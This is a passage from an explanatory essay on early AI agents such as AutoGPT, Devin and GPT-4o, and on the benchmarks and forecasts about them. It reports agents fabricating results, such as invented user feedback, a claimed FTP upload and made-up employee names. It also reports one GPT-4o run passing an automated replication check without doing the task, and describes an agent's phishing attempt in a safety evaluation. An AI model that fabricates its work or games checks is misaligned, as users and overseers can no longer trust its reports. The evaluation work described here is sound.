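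She argued that such a machine would need two things that language models lacked. The first was a causal model of the world, which distinguishes causes from mere correlations. Umbrellas and wet streets occur together, but someone with a causal model knows that folding the umbrellas will not dry the street. An agent needs this knowledge to work out what its actions will change.

The other requirement was that an agent keep its goal when its understanding of the world changes. Suppose a company tells an agent to raise its profit, and the figure the agent has been tracking turns out to leave out refunds. A human manager would stop using that figure but still try to raise profit, because the figure was only a way to measure it. Constantin thought that nobody knew how to build a machine that would do this reliably, and that AutoGPT was at best a weak approximation of one.

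Constantin's timescale also depended on her view of the AI industry. *Rethinking AI*, a later post in which she withdraws much of the essay, quotes her 2023 expectation that the breakthrough would have to come from "rare maverick dreamer types" willing to work for years outside the mainstream. She had assumed that departing from the prevailing methods would ruin a researcher's career and that nobody would fund it. By the later post, she believed that a large enough prize would attract money and talent, and that the industry would eventually build full minds. She still thought that goal-seeking involved something special that current models lacked.

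Mowshowitz had challenged the same assumption in April 2023. He was unsure how hard the technical problems were but could not imagine a shortage of people trying to solve them, since a working agent would be so valuable. He also expected causal understanding to develop on its own as models improved, because he did not see how anything could model the world well without it. He agreed that AutoGPT lacked lasting goals and that this might be its fatal weakness, but thought better code around the model could supply them to a human standard after years of tinkering by "the whole internet".

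Constantin's essay distinguished a human "autopilot", in which people follow familiar routines, from the effort of thinking a situation through. Mowshowitz inferred that even on her view, an AutoGPT-style program might handle routine computer work, which fills most working hours and is worth a great deal of money. An agent could therefore pass the thresholds for use and bounded tasks without contradicting her forecast. It is less clear whether an agent could complete professional projects on autopilot alone.

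### Was the missing part in the scaffold or in the model?

People agreed that the programs of April 2023 worked badly, but disagreed about whether the problem was the scaffolds that Richards and Nakajima had written or the model that OpenAI had trained. Volunteers could repair the scaffolds in weeks, but a problem with the model would mean waiting for the next one. If agents needed something that no language model could learn, the wait might last decades.

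Users complained that they had to watch AutoGPT in case it got caught in a loop. Mowshowitz thought this was "easy enough to fix", and a few lines of code can indeed interrupt the model when its latest command matches an earlier one. But if the model has no other approach to the problem, it will next propose a slightly different version of the command that failed.

Herd put the most faith in the scaffold, though he expected better models to help too. Siqi Chen counted on GPT-5 and saw the loop as a simple addition. Latent Space also looked mainly to the model, concluding that reliable agents would probably need better ones. It cited "Sparks of AGI", a paper on GPT-4 that had named planning as a notable weakness. Dan Chen, who looked at the same programs within weeks of Latent Space, disagreed about which skill was missing. He wrote that agents' planning was ahead of their ability to act reliably.

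With an unrepaired error rate of 5% per step, a fifty-step job comes out right about 8% of the time. To come out right more than half the time, it needs a rate below 1.4%. A new model could reach that rate by making about a quarter as many errors. A better scaffold could reach it with the old model, but only if it could find and repair nearly three errors in four.

An agent can often check software it has written by running the code. For market research, AutoGPT had to ask the model to criticise its own work, and Karpathy had just observed that these models do not know their own limitations. The case for the scaffold was therefore much stronger for programming than for the business goals in most demonstrations. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went much further and treated accumulating errors as an objection to language models in general.

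Mowshowitz expected that so much tinkering would quickly reveal what was hard for the model itself and what needed "only" the right scaffold. He forecast early gains from better memory, tools and prompts, but tied the larger changes to GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If the model was the obstacle, a better one should sharply improve even a crude loop, while years of work on the loop around GPT-4 should achieve little.

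Since language models can write code, an agent might also improve its own scaffold. This possibility produced the only numerical forecasts about agents from that spring. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that had called for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI development, held a two-day workshop with about 20 forecasters and specialists. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, published the median answers on 16 May:

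- If governments did not restrict access to the models, there was a 90% chance that agents would improve their own "wrappers", meaning their scaffolds.
- If rules stopped models from calling themselves through the companies' paid interfaces, the chance fell to 67%.
- If the United States also banned the open release of powerful models, it fell to 60%.

The participants gave the access rules a 7% chance of existing by 2027. Weighting the first two answers by that figure gives 0.93 × 90% + 0.07 × 67%, or about 88%. This estimate is rough, because only five or six people answered a typical question, and Aldred warned that the forecasts had low to moderate resilience, meaning that new information could easily shift them.

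The bigger problem is that the published forecast includes no date for the self-improvement and no threshold for how much improvement would count. An agent that rewrote one of its own prompts and then did slightly better would satisfy a loose reading. Aldred called the process recursive self-improvement, which usually suggests that each improvement makes the next one easier until progress accelerates out of control. An agent that edits its scaffold but not its model can fix only the faults in the scaffold, so how far the process could go depended on how many of the agent's faults were there, which was still unsettled.

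## How the 2023 agents failed in use and in tests

Avram Piltch, a technology journalist, spent a couple of weeks with AutoGPT and BabyAGI and could not find one practical job that either did well. He described his trials in *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI's New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*, published by Tom's Hardware on 22 April 2023. In his most successful run, he asked AutoGPT for a three-page website for an imaginary company, Geek-in-Chief Designs, with one page for a privacy policy saying that the company collected no user data. He also listed stopping as a goal, because he had seen how long these runs could last.

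After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, AutoGPT had produced three web pages. In the privacy policy, it wrote that the company might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour. On the home page, it praised a team of experienced developers who did not exist. During the run, it wrote in its notes about uploading the pages to a web server. Piltch had given it no login details and knew of no upload command, yet in its next notes it mentioned "our successes with FTP(S) transfer" (FTP is an old way of sending files to a server).

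Piltch also asked AutoGPT for a Windows tutorial. It wrote a draft and proposed testing it on a group of users, and Piltch approved the test to see what would happen. About ten seconds later, AutoGPT reported that it had refined the tutorial based on their feedback. The text had barely changed, and it still confused the Windows 11 Start menu with a separate product called Start11.

BabyAGI did no better when Piltch asked for five Windows guides. It made a list and wrote the first guide, then replaced the list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. He had to stop it manually.

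### Twelve tasks from ARC Evals

Researchers who kept full records saw much the same problems, which is stronger evidence than one reviewer's bad two weeks. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) examined how close agents were to earning money, acquiring computers and copying themselves without human help. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at ARC Evals, a safety research group now called METR, built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's model Claude. All four could run code, and three could also browse the web and hand subtasks to helper agents.

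Each agent attempted the same 12 tasks, and a person graded the results. The agents completed the task in 9 of the 48 runs and partly completed it in 3 more. The successes all came from four tasks: finding a password in a set of files, making a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles and looking up a vote count on Wikipedia. The eight tasks that no agent completed included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture.

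The hardest tasks included a phishing attack, in which the agent had to trick a student into revealing a Harvard password. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the emails. One GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It asked a helper to research the student without mentioning Harvard, so the helper researched someone else with the same name. The agent then wrote an email praising the student for the other person's work. It built an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page, tried to sign up for web hosting with an invented email address, and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong part of a page.

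Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents could often propose a plausible plan and carry out many of its steps, but consistently failed to get past difficulties. This fits Dan Chen's impression that agents were better at planning than at acting reliably. Kinniment's team still expected that further training could produce much better agents, even if that training had another purpose.

### How the loop produced these failures

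The agents repeated themselves, lost parts of their goals, fabricated results, claimed abilities they lacked, and failed to stop or ask for help. The way the programs built their prompts helped cause each of these faults.

Repetition is the easiest failure to explain. A model that receives nearly the same text twice will produce nearly the same continuation, especially if it always picks the most likely next token, as it did in the tests by Kinniment and colleagues. If a command fails and the error message doesn't help, the next prompt differs from the last mainly by containing the failed command once more, and the model proposes it again. For one of the four agents, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in such a loop. At least three of the ARC Evals agents got into loops, although only one of the four had a context window less than four times the size of AutoGPT's. This counts against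 a popular explanation at the time, AutoGPT's short memory. BabyAGI also repeated itself because it prompted the model to revise the task list after every task, and nothing required the model to produce the five guides it had promised.

The privacy policy may be an example of a lost goal. AutoGPT kept the user's goals in its main prompt, but a helper agent saw only the message the main agent wrote for it. In the website run, the plan was for a helper to create the pages. If the message left out the rule about user data, the helper would have written a standard privacy policy, which usually says that a company collects data. This is a guess, because Piltch did not publish the message, but the phishing agent's failure to mention Harvard had the same effect.

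The agents fabricated results such as the user feedback because the scaffold returned real results only for commands that it ran. Anything else the model wrote, including a statement that users had replied, went into the same history as the search results and file contents, and the model's next call used all of it in the same way. For the same reason, BabyAGI made up a weather forecast, and an agent that had to find a company's new employees in an ARC Evals run invented their names and email addresses.

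The upload shows how the model could come to treat an invented ability as real. AutoGPT's reply format limited the model to a list of commands, but the thoughts and plan were free text and could include actions that no command could perform. One step later, the planned upload was part of the record, and the model wrote as if it had happened. BabyAGI's sample objective, to solve world hunger, produced tasks such as establishing food banks and working with governments.

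Piltch thought the agents' biggest problem was that they never asked him anything. A human designer would have asked what Geek-in-Chief Designs did. AutoGPT's prompt specified that there would be no user assistance, and the early command list had no command for asking the user a question. Users could type a correction whenever AutoGPT paused for approval, as a reader pointed out under the article after Piltch wrote that they had no chance to step in before the whole job was done. But they had to notice what was missing, which was part of the work the agent was supposed to take over. Stopping was also a problem, because BabyAGI had no way to finish and AutoGPT finished only when the model judged from its unreliable record that the goal was met.

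### How errors compound

Faults like these are more likely to ruin a long job than a short one. If each step is right with probability *p* and no error is corrected, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step job succeeds 36% of the time. To succeed half the time, a 50-step job needs 98.6% per step.

| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 50 steps | Length at which the odds are even |
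|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.5% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 8% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | about 693 steps |

Making a tenth as many errors therefore lets an agent do jobs about ten times as long.

Yann LeCun applied the same formula to language models themselves. These models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from text that includes their own earlier output. If every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. According to *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), a set of notes from that May, he concluded that such models drift from the correct answer exponentially, that the current architecture could not fix this, and that the models would have a very short shelf life. In a slide for a talk at Harvard,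 LeCun (2024) wrote, "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed." *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* gives an example in which a model with a 1% error rate per token has a probability of about 0.86 of making an error within 200 tokens.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and that no error can be corrected. Critics had disputed the last assumption from the start. On 27 March 2023, Gwern (2023), a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that LeCun was wrong to think that error could only grow, and cited "inner monologue", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. One participant in the discussion under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* argues that a model can write down a wrong answer this way, notice the mistake and correct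 it.

Another participant in that discussion defended LeCun with a chess example. A model analysing a game writes that the queen has been captured when it has not. Chess books do not contain such mistakes, so the model has seen few examples of how to recover from them. It continues as if the queen were gone, and its moves get stranger. To learn recovery by imitation, it would need a vast collection of models' mistakes with corrections, and the participant thought nobody was ever likely to assemble one. Developers later got round the shortage by having models attempt tasks and training them on those attempts.

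Repair makes an enormous difference to the arithmetic. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which the system is always in one of two states, on track or off it. Suppose an agent on track slips off with probability *e* at each step, and an agent off track gets back with probability *r*. Its chance of being on track after *n* steps is then:

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

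If *e* is 5% and *r* is zero, this is the old formula, and the agent has a 36% chance of being on track after 20 steps. If *r* is 20% instead, the chance levels off at 80% and is the same after 50 steps as after 5,000. An agent can avoid exponential decline even if it is fairly slow to find its mistakes, as long as it eventually finds them and can still undo them.

The agents of 2023 could correct their own mistakes only sometimes. Kinniment and colleagues saw theirs recover from some mistakes, especially when an error message was informative. They also saw agents misread errors, for instance by concluding that a password was invalid when the fault was in the code. When an agent invented user feedback or researched the wrong person, no error message appeared, so it had almost no chance of correcting itself. LeCun's formula described such runs fairly well. It was much weaker as a claim about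 every autoregressive model, because it assumed that these models would never be able to correct their mistakes. LeCun still repeated his conclusion at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. A month later, Willison judged that good coding agents, which can check their work by running it, already existed.

### AutoGPT against small trained models

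In June 2023, Yang, Yue and He measured how often AutoGPT succeeded in two simulated settings (*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*). One was WebShop, the simulated shop that the ReAct team had used, and the other was ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. The three researchers compared AutoGPT with small models that others had trained for each setting to imitate demonstrations.

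The team entered each task as AutoGPT's goal and turned the possible actions into tools. AutoGPT did poorly when the prompt only described the tools, so they added one to three worked examples. These are the success rates:

| System | WebShop (50 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 games) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
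| AutoGPT with Vicuna, an open model | 0% | 0% |
| Small trained model | 22.7% | 30.6% |
| Always buying the first search result | 6% | not applicable |

The WebShop lead over the trained model was less than one purchase in 50, so that result is better called a draw. On ALFWorld, AutoGPT with GPT-4 clearly beat a trained model, winning 65 games to 41, even though nobody had trained AutoGPT for the game.

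The step limits make AutoGPT's scores somewhat lower than they should be. It could take only 20 actions per task on WebShop, while the trained model could take 100. On ALFWorld, the limits were 35 and 50, respectively. With GPT-4, AutoGPT bought nothing in 16 of the 50 shopping tasks, while the trained model always bought something. AutoGPT chose correctly in 12 of its 34 purchases, or 35%. Still, ReAct had completed 40% of its 500 WebShop tests in 2022 with an older model and a much simpler scaffold. The two studies used different samples of tasks, so the comparison does not prove that ReAct was better, but it provides no evidence that AutoGPT's more complex scaffold helped.

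The weaker models matter because some people ran AutoGPT only on GPT-3.5. Vicuna failed every task because it could not produce replies in the required format. With Claude, AutoGPT finished 79% of the ALFWorld games but achieved the goal in only about one in ten of those.

These scores also offer evidence about whether the agents failed because of the scaffold or the model. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the same scaffold, the success rate on ALFWorld rose more than sixfold. The ARC Evals team saw a smaller improvement when it ran two versions of GPT-4 in nearly the same scaffold. The released version, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than an earlier one.

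But a further experiment showed that the prompt mattered too. At each step, the team asked the small trained model what it would do and added its suggestion, which they called an "additional opinion", to AutoGPT's prompt, with advice to use it as a reference and judge independently. On WebShop, one suggestion per step raised GPT-4's success rate from 24% to 30%, and five raised it to 32%. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 12% to 20% with one suggestion and 23% with five. When the team gave GPT-3.5 random suggestions instead, its rate fell to 6%, no better than buying the first item.

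On ALFWorld the trained model was a worse adviser, because it often got stuck and repeated an action. GPT-4 rejected most of its suggestions and improved slightly, to 51.5%, while GPT-3.5 dropped from 7.5% to 3.0%. In one game, the adviser suggested going to shelf 2, where GPT-3.5 had just been. GPT-3.5 chose to go back, and justified this in AutoGPT's criticism field, which was meant to catch mistakes, by writing that it should have been more thorough the first time.

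Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT had shown potential for practical use, which is generous given that it failed three-quarters of the shopping tasks even with worked examples in the prompt. The advice helped most where someone had already trained a decent model for the task, and no such model existed for a goal like starting a business.

### WebArena

Later that summer, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) at Carnegie Mellon University built *WebArena*, a harder test based on ordinary web chores. It contains working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and the management pages of an online store, along with tools such as a map and a copy of Wikipedia. They wrote 812 tasks from 241 templates. In one task, the agent has to find out when the user last bought shampoo. In another, it has to plan an efficient route round Pittsburgh's art museums and write it into a file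 on the code-sharing site.

WebArena counts a task as completed if the outcome is correct, whatever steps led to it. If the task is to post a question in the New York forum, a program checks that the latest post is in that forum and contains the question. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not list, and the right response is to say so. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, averaging 110 seconds per task.

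The agents were plain loops with two worked examples in the prompt, not copies of AutoGPT. The best one, using GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Some accounts, such as the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), give 10.59%, the best score in an earlier version of the paper.

GPT-4's overall score rose from 11.70% to 14.41% when the team removed an instruction to stop if it believed a task was impossible. With that instruction, it gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Without it, GPT-4 completed 13.02% of the possible tasks, up from 8.63%, but recognised only 44% of the impossible ones, down from 78%. The model was bad at judging whether it could succeed, and changing the prompt could only reduce one kind of mistake by increasing the other. A better command list would therefore not have fixed AutoGPT's trouble with stopping.

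GPT-4 was also inconsistent. The team found that it succeeded at every version of a task for only four of 61 templates. Versions of the same task could differ in difficulty. Copying one named project on the code-sharing site is simple, for example, but copying all of Facebook's projects means repeating the same steps many times. A video of an agent doing one would have been poor evidence that it could do the other.

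Agents have since improved a great deal on WebArena. *WebOperator* (2025) lists a score of 53.0% for ScribeAgent, a 2024 system that used OpenAI's later model GPT-4o. Some researchers now use a cleaned-up selection of 165 tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025), which uses this selection, says that many of the original tasks cannot be done and cites the human score of 78%. That score is weak support for the claim, because Zhou and colleagues traced half of the human failures to people misreading the task or leaving an answer or action incomplete.

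### GAIA

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark that tested AutoGPT most directly, came out in November 2023. Its makers included LeCun and Craig Swift, who worked for AutoGPT. It has 466 questions that are easy to understand but tedious to answer. One asks how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The person who wrote the question needed eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer, 90. Each question has one short correct answer, so a program can mark the responses.

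Level 1 questions generally take up to five steps and at most one tool. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of either. The scores were:

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average time at Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2 minutes |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 minutes |
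| GPT-4 with plugins picked by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.7 minutes |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 minutes |

The paper's text calls AutoGPT disappointing even at Level 1 compared with GPT-4 alone, but its results show AutoGPT ahead at that level. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), which reports scores on GAIA's private test questions, also puts AutoGPT ahead at Level 1 and gives it 5.0% overall against 4.0% for GPT-4. The text therefore seems to be mistaken about Level 1, though right about Level 2. Weighting the scores by the number of questions at each level gives AutoGPT about 22 correct answers out of 466 and GPT-4 alone about 20. The loop and web access added about two correct answers, and AutoGPT took slightly longer than a person.

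GPT-4 did much better when a person chose its plugins, with about 68 correct answers. This suggests that AutoGPT lost a good deal by choosing its tools badly, although Mialon and colleagues thought that its prompt and settings might also have contributed. AutoGPT's score fell almost to zero when the questions became a few steps longer, while the human score fell by only two points. The compounding formula predicts roughly this difference between a system that cannot repair its errors and one that can. But the longer questions also required more kinds of tools, so length may not explain the whole difference.

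By 2025 the gap had narrowed considerably. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8% of GAIA's 165 public questions, at about $4 a question. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% and 49.7% in two scaffolds, so the choice of scaffold made almost no difference to that model's score. The GAIA and WebArena scores from 2024 and 2025 come from models that their makers have since replaced, so they are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now. The 12 ARC Evals tasks have no comparable later score because the team meant them as a pilot for future evaluations.

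### Decline and redesign

People lost interest in AutoGPT well before these benchmark results were complete. The main evidence is the slowdown in its GitHub stars, but this evidence is indirect because stars measure attention rather than use.

The block-based AutoGPT Platform takes most decisions away from the model, which now works only inside some of the steps that the user lays out. This prevents several of the old failures, because the workflow cannot replace its own task list halfway through, ends when the last block has run, and uploads something only if the user has added a block for it. The model can still invent a team of developers for the home page, but the user can see which block produced the text and add a check after it.

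The drawback is that someone has to work out the steps beforehand, which AutoGPT was meant to do. But the procedure is saved, and the user can run it again with one word changed. Xiao had found that the original program lacked this feature.

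## Forecasts and results from mid-2023 to the end of 2024

Despite AutoGPT's failures, prominent people in the industry made new forecasts about agents from July 2023. Most of these forecasts included dates, and they usually allowed more time than enthusiasts had in April. Companies also began to sell products they described as agents, so outsiders could test the idea on something more finished than a hobby project.

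### Suleyman's million-dollar test

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was running Inflection, one of the start-ups that Kahn thought free agents might threaten. In July 2023, he proposed a replacement for the Turing test in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023). A machine passes the original test if judges cannot tell it from a person in a written conversation. Suleyman thought language models had almost passed that test, and that it revealed little about what they could achieve.

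In his version, an AI gets $100,000 and the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". It has to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person may approve some decisions, open the bank account and sign the papers.

Suleyman wrote that something like this "could be as little as two years away", or July 2025 at the earliest. He counted AutoGPT among the ingredients already in place, but thought that reliable memory and hierarchical planning, which fits many goals and subgoals into one process, were still missing. He added that developers were working hard to combine language models with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the success or failure of its own attempts.

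The test is very hard, since few human shopkeepers increase their money tenfold in a few months. An agent could complete most professional projects and still fail it. The test is also too easy, because Suleyman didn't limit the number of attempts. If a thousand people each gave an agent $100,000, one might get rich from a lucky product while the other 999 lost money.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2024, Suleyman said that AI would be able to create and run its own business within five years, according to *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*, a press report. The two statements are compatible, since two years was his earliest date and five years his latest, but "two years" on its own is a much bolder forecast. In January 2026, six months after the earliest date, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) quoted him as still waiting for an agent to pass.

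### Personal assistants and the Rabbit R1

In November 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates predicted in *AI is about to completely change how you use computers* that within five years people would just tell their device what they wanted, instead of opening one app to write and another to buy tickets. Fortune (2023) highlighted his promise that anyone online would be able to have an AI personal assistant "far beyond today's technology".

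Gates distinguished agents from bots, which work inside one app, wait for a request and keep no memory of the user afterwards. A travel bot finds hotels within a budget. His agent would also take into account whether the user likes to return to the same place every year, and would book the right sort of restaurant. The user would still make the final decisions, so this agent would depend more on memory and access to many services than on independence.

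He acknowledged that nobody had worked out how to store an agent's information about its user, that agents had no standard way to communicate with one another, and that models still generated false information. His five-year forecast runs until November 2028, so at the end of 2024 it was too early to tell whether it was right or premature.

In *What to Expect in AI in 2024* (2023), a collection of predictions from Stanford University's HAI institute, the computer scientist Peter Norvig described 2023 as the year of chatting with AI. He predicted that in 2024 agents would "get stuff done for you", such as making reservations and planning a trip. In the same collection, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson expected companies to adopt AI on a large scale in 2024 but thought it would rarely automate a whole job.

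A start-up called Rabbit soon offered almost exactly what Norvig had described. In January 2024 it announced the R1, a small orange device with a push-to-talk button, and in April it began shipping it for $199. The public radio station WHYY reported in *First there were AI chatbots. Now AI assistants can order Ubers and book vacations* that the R1 would order meals, call a car and book a family holiday. Rabbit credited this to a "large action model", which was supposed to learn how people use websites and apps and then do the same.

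At launch the R1 worked with only four services: Uber, the food delivery company DoorDash, Spotify and the image generator Midjourney. Lance Ulanoff tested it for TechRadar's *Rabbit R1 AI companion* and could not get most of them to work. He could not finish signing in to DoorDash, and Spotify would not take requests from the device without a paid account. When he pointed the camera at his fridge and asked for help planning a meal, the R1 described the food. He asked again for a suggestion, and it replied that it could not order food.

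Rabbit's sales, like AutoGPT's stars, reflected curiosity more than usefulness. The company sold more than 100,000 of the devices, but its founder, Jesse Lyu, said that people used only about 5,000 of them daily, according to the technology site 9to5Google.

By November, Rabbit had issued more than 20 updates, and its second action model could operate any website. It then added a "teach mode", which Lazzaro (2024) described in Fortune's newsletter *Eye on AI*. To teach the R1 to draft a tweet, a tester told it to click the icon that opens the text box, click inside the box, type the text, and so on. Lazzaro noted that this took far more work than writing the tweet on a phone. Rabbit hoped that most users would eventually buy these lessons from one another, as they buy apps. Each lesson was a workflow spelled out by a person, so Rabbit had moved in the same direction as AutoGPT's makers.

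Norvig's forecast was right if he meant that companies would sell products that could sometimes do these things. If he meant that people could leave their bookings to an agent, the R1 fell far short of that.

### SWE-bench and Devin

A benchmark called SWE-bench gave a clearer measure of progress in programming. Its tasks are GitHub issues (bug reports or feature requests) from open-source projects such as Django, a widely used tool for building websites. Programmers have already resolved each issue. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to resolve the issue by changing the code.

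Suppose someone files an issue because a calendar function crashes on 29 February. The agent has to find the function among hundreds of files, work out the cause and edit the code. A scoring program then runs unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of behaviour. One test might call the function with 29 February, while others check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The agent passes only if the code passes every test. Scoring this way takes little effort and is consistent, but a fix can pass the tests and still be too clumsy for the project's maintainers to accept.

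In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced a coding agent called Devin. Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* reports that Devin resolved 13.86% of issues on the SWE-bench test. The previous best was 1.96%, or 4.80% for models that were told which files to edit. Cognition explained in its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) that it preferred SWE-bench to older tests because those covered only single functions. Devin's score was seven times the previous unaided best, but it still failed about six issues out of seven, which is a poor rate for a product presented as a software engineer.

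Researchers at Princeton University nearly matched Devin with a free program, SWE-agent, which resolved 12.29% of issues, according to The Decoder. The gap of about 1.5 percentage points may have been luck, because Cognition tested Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks, and chance can easily shift a score that much in a sample of that size.

SWE-agent also bears on the argument from spring 2023 about whether agents needed better scaffolds or better models. It gave existing models such as GPT-4 commands designed for looking through and editing a large body of code. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, puts GPT-4's score without such help at about 2%, so a better scaffold had multiplied the score by about six with no change to the model. This was the best result yet for people who favored better scaffolds, and it came in programming, where their case was strongest.

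Cognition also claimed that Devin could do real jobs on Upwork, a website for freelance work, and published a video of one. In April 2024, Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel, reviewed the video and concluded that Devin had not done the job the client had advertised, and that it had written code with errors and then fixed them. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, the client then released a video supporting Brown.

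Independent trials became easier in December 2024, when Cognition opened Devin to the public for $500 a month. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports a month-long trial in which three data scientists at Answer.AI, a research lab, gave Devin 20 tasks. Devin succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. TweakTown's 85% failure rate counts the inconclusive tasks as failures. Devin succeeded at the first two tasks the team tried and at one of the remaining 18.

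The Answer.AI team was more bothered that it could find no pattern in the results. Devin would fail at a task that looked much like one it had completed. Users could not tell in advance which 15% of jobs would work, so they could not hand over just those and do the rest themselves. They had to check everything, and the team lost a lot of time trying to rescue failed attempts.

An employee of another AI company, Liquid AI, gave Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports that Devin completed one, the simplest, and partly completed another, for $212 in usage charges. Across the two trials, Devin fully succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts, or 13%. That happens to be close to its SWE-bench score, although the tasks were quite different and both trials were small.

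Liquid AI still kept its subscription. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same tester had come to expect Devin to do 30–50% of a job and leave the rest to a person. Devin tended to reach dead ends and then do far too much work to get out of them, for example by adding more and more simulated components to test one complicated function. The tester got better results by first splitting the function into smaller ones. Devin could therefore be worth paying for without passing the threshold for bounded tasks, as long as the user was a programmer who could see when it was stuck.

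### Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a few months after leaving OpenAI. He predicted that by 2027 the chatbot would have given way to "something that looks a lot like a drop-in remote worker". This agent would join a company like a new employee, message its colleagues, use their software, and spend the equivalent of weeks completing a big project by itself. Such an agent would be well above the threshold for professional projects.

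He argued that existing models were already clever enough for much of this work but were "hobbled" by faults that developers could fix. Part of his evidence came from METR's tests of agents, in which the same underlying GPT-4 model scored 5% before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, 20% in the version OpenAI first released, and nearly 40% with later training, tools and a better scaffold.

The first fault was that a model has no information about the company using it. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart recruit who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents. He suggested that a model with a very long context window could process them all at once.

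The second was that models could not work on anything for long. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in a 40-hour week. He estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, or a few minutes of human thought, before it strayed from the task or got stuck. He expected an enormous jump in what it could do if it could keep going for millions of tokens.

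The third was that models could not yet use a computer and all its programs the way people do. Aschenbrenner thought this would be the easiest to fix.

His argument about context was the weakest of these. By his own figures, context windows had already grown from 2,000 tokens to more than a million, but no AI colleague existed yet. He conceded that the longer windows mostly helped models read long texts rather than produce long stretches of work.

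Aschenbrenner allowed for large errors in his forecast and wrote that the industry might get stuck with "merely expert chatbots". He called Devin an early glimpse of what was coming but admitted he did not know how well it worked. He also expected companies to be slow to adopt intermediate agents, because fitting a half-capable system into an office takes a lot of tedious work. A true drop-in worker would need much less of it, so the economic effects might arrive suddenly.

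### What GPT-4o could do without help

Two months later, OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a newer and cheaper model than GPT-4. Its test results showed how far the model was from working alone. Some of the tests covered autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning the skills a model would need to copy itself, improve itself and acquire resources. In one task, GPT-4o had to use an account on Microsoft's cloud service to set up an open language model that other programs could use. Some versions of the tasks included hints or asked for only one part of the job.

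| Test | GPT-4o's result |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | 0% in 100 trials |
| Selected machine-learning engineering tasks from METR | 0 of 10 trials |
| SWE-bench, one attempt per issue | 19% |
| OpenAI's coding interview for researchers, at least one success in 100 attempts | 95% |

The 95% isn't comparable with the other figures because it measures how often at least one of many attempts succeeds. A model with a 3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts are useful if somebody can pick out the good answer, but a person who hands a job to an agent and leaves needs the first attempt to work.

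GPT-4o often managed individual steps of the replication tasks, such as creating login keys or connecting to a remote machine. It then spent a long time on simple mistakes, some of which came from inventing details of the software it was using. A few runs passed the automatic check without doing the task. In one, GPT-4o started a web server that accepted requests in the right format but ignored the requirement to have a language model answer them. OpenAI's staff discovered this only when they examined the runs themselves.

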